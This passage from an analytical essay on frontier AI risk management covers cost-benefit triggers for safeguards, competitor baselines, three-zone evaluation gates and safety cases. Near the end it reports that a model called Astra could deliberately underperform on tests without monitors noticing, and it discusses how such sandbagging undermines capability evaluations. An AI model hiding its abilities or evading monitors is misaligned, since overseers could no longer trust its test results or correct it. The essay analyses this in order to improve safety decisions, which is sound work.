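Weak safeguards have a higher trigger because they prevent less harm for the money spent, but that doesn't justify releasing the model without any, since the developer could also withhold it. Suppose withholding the model would prevent all the harm but forfeit 6 units of benefit, and that a dangerous model would cause 50 units of harm. If the safeguards avert 80% of the harm, withholding the model is the better choice only when *p* is above 50%. That threshold falls to 12.5% if they avert only 20%.

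Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object to this style of reasoning. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. Nobody knows whether *H* is 50, but the decision often doesn't require knowing. If *p* is 13% and safeguards avert 80% of the harm, they are worthwhile whenever a dangerous model would do more than about ten times as much harm as the safeguards cost. Someone who puts that ratio at 20 and someone who puts it at 20,000 can therefore agree to use the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues mention a similar method from climate planning, Robust Decision Making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does acceptably in most of them.

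A more serious problem is that the company pays for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company only 2% of the harm. For the company, *H* would then be 1 rather than 50, and the trigger would be 125%. A company that filled in the formula honestly but counted only its own losses wouldn't add safeguards even if it were certain the model was dangerous.

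### What if harm rises smoothly?

The formula treats a model as harmless below the threshold and fully dangerous above it. Real harm probably rises more gradually. Suppose a model with uplift *U* causes 50 × (*U* − 1) units of harm, and the threshold is an uplift of 2. One model certainly has an uplift of 1.9. A second has a 10% chance of an uplift of 2.1 and otherwise gives no help. Under a 2.5% trigger, the developer clears the first model and adds safeguards only to the second, even though the expected harm is 45 units from the first and 5.5 from the second.

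If harm rises smoothly, the developer should forget the threshold and compare the expected harm that safeguards would avert with their cost:

*e* × expected harm > *C*.

With the same numbers, safeguards are worthwhile once the average uplift, weighted by probability, exceeds 1.025. So there is still a minimal relevant effect, but it comes from the price of the safeguards. If they cost ten times as much and worked equally well, the minimum would rise to 1.25. Similarly, halving the price of the invented fatigue drug halved the improvement that patients needed.

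By this reasoning, the developer of a model whose dangerous uplift is real but small should still use safeguards that impose little burden, and save the more burdensome ones for models that help more. This also changes how to read an inconclusive trial such as Active Site's. The average uplift implied by its pooled interval is about 1.47, slightly above the estimate of 1.42, because a wide interval allows for some very large effects. On the assumptions above, safeguards would avert about 19 units of expected harm and impose a burden of 1 unit.

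In practice, though, outsiders can check a fixed threshold far more easily than an estimate of expected harm. An auditor can check whether a model solved more than 87 of 200 hacking tasks. Expected harm depends on numbers the auditor can't verify, such as how many groups will attempt a biological attack next year, and a developer that wants to release a model could halve the estimate by lowering that number from ten to five. This is partly why Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer to judge a model mainly by capability thresholds.

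A company could combine the two approaches by calculating several thresholds from expected harm, attaching stronger safeguards to each, and revising the thresholds on fixed dates rather than in response to an awkward result. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain. Their survey of company policies on hacking includes a rare numerical example from Magic, which builds coding models. Magic sets a critical threshold at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But it also considers whether a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power would have "a substantial chance" of breaking such infrastructure, a phrase as vague as any in the larger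 companies' policies.

### Five small steps

A numerical threshold can still fail if the comparator changes from one trial to the next, as it can in non-inferiority trials. Suppose a painkiller beats placebo by 10 points, and each successor is 2 points worse than the drug before it. If each successor is tested against its predecessor in a large enough trial, all of them can pass a 3-point margin, even though the fifth is no better than placebo.

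The same thing can happen to AI models, except that the danger grows. Suppose each of five models in a row is 1.3 times as helpful to attackers as the one before.

| Model | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 2 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 4 | 1.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 5 | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold |

A developer with a twofold threshold should act at the third model. If it compares each model only with its predecessor, it never acts.

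Small steps are also harder to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting a 1.3-fold difference in a rare outcome, a trial would have to record more than 600 successes, compared with fewer than 40 for the 3.7-fold difference. A company that always compares neighboring models would probably find no significant uplift in any trial, and it could report every result truthfully.

The steps also get larger in absolute terms. If 2% of novices succeed without any of the models, the first model adds 0.6 percentage points and the fifth adds 1.7. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing increases in risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

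Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn of the same accumulation in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, though they compare it to a slowly boiling frog, not to drug trials. They think measuring a model's risk against a baseline is generally sensible, but they worry about using competitors' models as that baseline. At least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks appeared to allow this in October 2025.

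### Dangerous compared with what?

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a *pre-AI* baseline as a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a *post-AI* baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use.

The strongest argument for a post-AI baseline concerns models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such a model adds little risk if it only offers abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below the frontier. This is reasonable for any one release, but the best models keep improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months,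 a model with a quarter of the best model's horizon is only about seven months behind. It would qualify for the lighter measures even if the best model of seven months ago was dangerous.

The Berkeley paper warns of a "slippery slope" and rejects comparisons with every available model, because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards. Under Meta's policy, as Williams and colleagues describe it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if the feared attack wouldn't happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would cross the threshold, since attackers could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what open models already provide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety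 Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies will tolerate.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the idea of marginal risk altogether. It argues that if a careless laboratory had a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, it would be absurd to judge it only by how much it adds to the danger from others.

The arithmetic supports this argument, at least for accidents. If ten such laboratories already exist, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 9.6%. An eleventh raises it to 10.5%. That increase of 0.9 percentage points is almost as large as if the eleventh were the only laboratory, so the existence of the others hardly excuses it. Deliberate misuse is different because an attacker needs only one model. If an equally capable model without safeguards is free to download, adding safeguards to another may prevent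 very little. But Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may still do more harm by combining the two models than they could with either alone.

The loss formula can settle much of this dispute. Rivals' models affect *e*, the share of harm that a company's safeguards would avert. Suppose most attackers would switch to a rival's unprotected model, so that *e* falls from 80% to 5%. The trigger then rises from 2.5% to 40%, and the company has a fair argument for weaker safeguards. But the capability is as dangerous as before, and the public is no safer. Developers should therefore use a fixed, pre-AI baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous, and consider rivals only when estimating how much harm their own safeguards would avert.

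Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. Its risk reports must cover the total risk that remains after safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small compared with other developers'.

But estimating *e* honestly is hard. Williams and colleagues note that a company must judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from incomplete public information, and may lack a rigorous way to measure even its own. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

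### A gate with three zones

With a single trigger, developers must make a decision even when another test could settle the question. Drug developers use the consider zone to avoid this, and other fields have similar middle zones. In Britain's nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Anthropic's checkpoint was also a middle zone. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, starts with cheap preliminary tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the dangerous ones.

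The loss formula can supply numbers for such a gate. In this invented example, the threshold is a twofold uplift over a fixed baseline, and the losses are the same as before. A model stays on the market for a year, with its costs and harms spread evenly over that time. The developer can run another trial, which costs 0.2 units and takes three months. The trial would clear 80% of models below the threshold and 2.5% of those above it. Until the results arrive, the model has interim safeguards that work as well as permanent ones.

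Leaving out the harm that safeguards can't prevent, the expected cost of each choice is

clear the model now: 40*p*

interim safeguards and another trial: 0.6 + 1.33*p*

safeguards for the whole year: 1.

The 0.6 is the sum of three months of safeguards (0.25), the trial (0.2) and the expected cost of a safe model failing the trial and keeping its safeguards for the other nine months (0.15). The 1.33*p* is the expected extra cost from the possibility that the model is dangerous. A dangerous model usually keeps its safeguards, but it occasionally passes the trial and loses them.

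| Probability that the model is over the threshold | Clear now | Interim safeguards and a trial | Safeguards all year | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1 | Clear |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1 | Interim safeguards and a trial |
| 13% | 5.2 | 0.77 | 1 | Interim safeguards and a trial |
| 50% | 20 | 1.27 | 1 | Safeguards |

The developer should clear the model if the probability is below 1.6%, require safeguards without further testing if it is above 30%, and otherwise test again under interim safeguards. The limit for clearing is lower than the earlier 2.5% because testing again is a less burdensome way to be careful. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a similar approach for security teams, in which an alert slightly below the trigger still goes to an investigator if the system's uncertainty about it is high.

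When a drug falls in the consider zone, the company can keep it in the laboratory while deciding what to do. An AI model may already be in use at that point, so its developer has to keep the safeguards on while testing continues.

Active Site's pooled result gives a probability of 13%, which is in the middle zone. If Anthropic's 2.8-fold bound replaces the doubling, the probability falls to about 1.5%, almost exactly the limit for clearing the model.

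### Where the gate breaks

The middle zone is useful only if another test can change the decision. For hacking, a few hundred well-chosen tasks might provide such a test within weeks. For biology, a trial that clears 80% of harmless models would need about 65 people to complete the core tasks, which would mean recruiting roughly 1,000 volunteers at Active Site's completion rate. If a cheaper trial cleared only 20% of harmless models, the cost of testing would start at 1.05, where a full year of safeguards counts as 1. The middle zone would then disappear, and the developer would return to a single trigger of 2.5%. If it kept the middle zone anyway, interim safeguards would become permanent, and the model would stay in the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in February 2026.

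Deception is a bigger problem for the gate. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a model is hiding its ability, and half of such models are dangerous. The probability of danger is then at least 2.5%, however badly the model scores. That is above the 1.6% limit, so the developer could never clear the model with a test on which it might be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's testers found that Astra could do this without the monitors noticing.

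*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that if a model can do this, every statement about its ability carries an error that nobody can measure. In the paper's example, the developer relies instead on protections that work regardless of the model's ability. Monitors inspect the code the model writes, and physical safeguards limit what that code can affect. These protections suit dangers that arise inside the developer's own systems, but they help much less when the model's output is advice to a stranger.

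The rule is also weak because it relies on the developer's own assumptions. If the developer put the harm from a dangerous model at 20 units instead of 50, the limit for clearing a model would rise from 1.6% to about 4%. No evaluation could show that the 20-unit estimate was wrong. Someone other than the developer should therefore estimate the harm before the test.

### An argument instead of a number

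Some developers are moving from fixed thresholds toward written arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers do the same.

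OpenAI took up the idea on September 28, 2026, the day it confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep emerging and make AI harder to analyze than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

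The Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026) describes the procedure. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every run that depends on it.

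One advantage of safety cases over a gate is that they put the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do with harm margins. They can also account for who will use a model, how well its safeguards work and whether the tests can be trusted, none of which appears in a test score. In its recommendations to the whole industry, Anthropic now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover, rather than list required controls for future models, which it found "overly rigid". Its own risk reports must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

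This approach still needs thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a developer can argue that a weak model is safe by showing that it can't cause severe harm. Once the model reaches a capability threshold, that argument no longer works and the developer has to add safeguards. Someone must still decide where the threshold lies and how sure to be that the model is below it.

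We also don't know how often senior leaders would approve a persuasive safety case for a dangerous model, though we can calculate how often a 200-task test would clear a model at the threshold. If each of three reviewers had an independent 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would veto the run 94% of the time. But reviewers who read the same document and work for the same company tend to miss the same things, so the true figure is probably lower.

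Developers could measure how often their reviewers miss serious flaws by borrowing the positive control from QT studies, in which researchers include a drug with a known effect to check that the study can detect it. A company could plant a serious flaw in each of 20 safety cases and give them to its reviewers mixed in with genuine ones. If the reviewers approved three of the 20, the estimated miss rate would be 15%, and a one-sided 95% confidence interval would extend up to 34%. The test would be small and somewhat artificial, but it would provide the first evidence of how well the reviewers catch serious flaws.

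A safety case can also include the numbers from a gate: the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, the baseline, the assumed harm and the share of that harm that safeguards would avert. Reviewers could then dispute a particular figure and check whether changing it would change the decision. If the case states only that the remaining risk is acceptable, they have to trust the developer's judgment.
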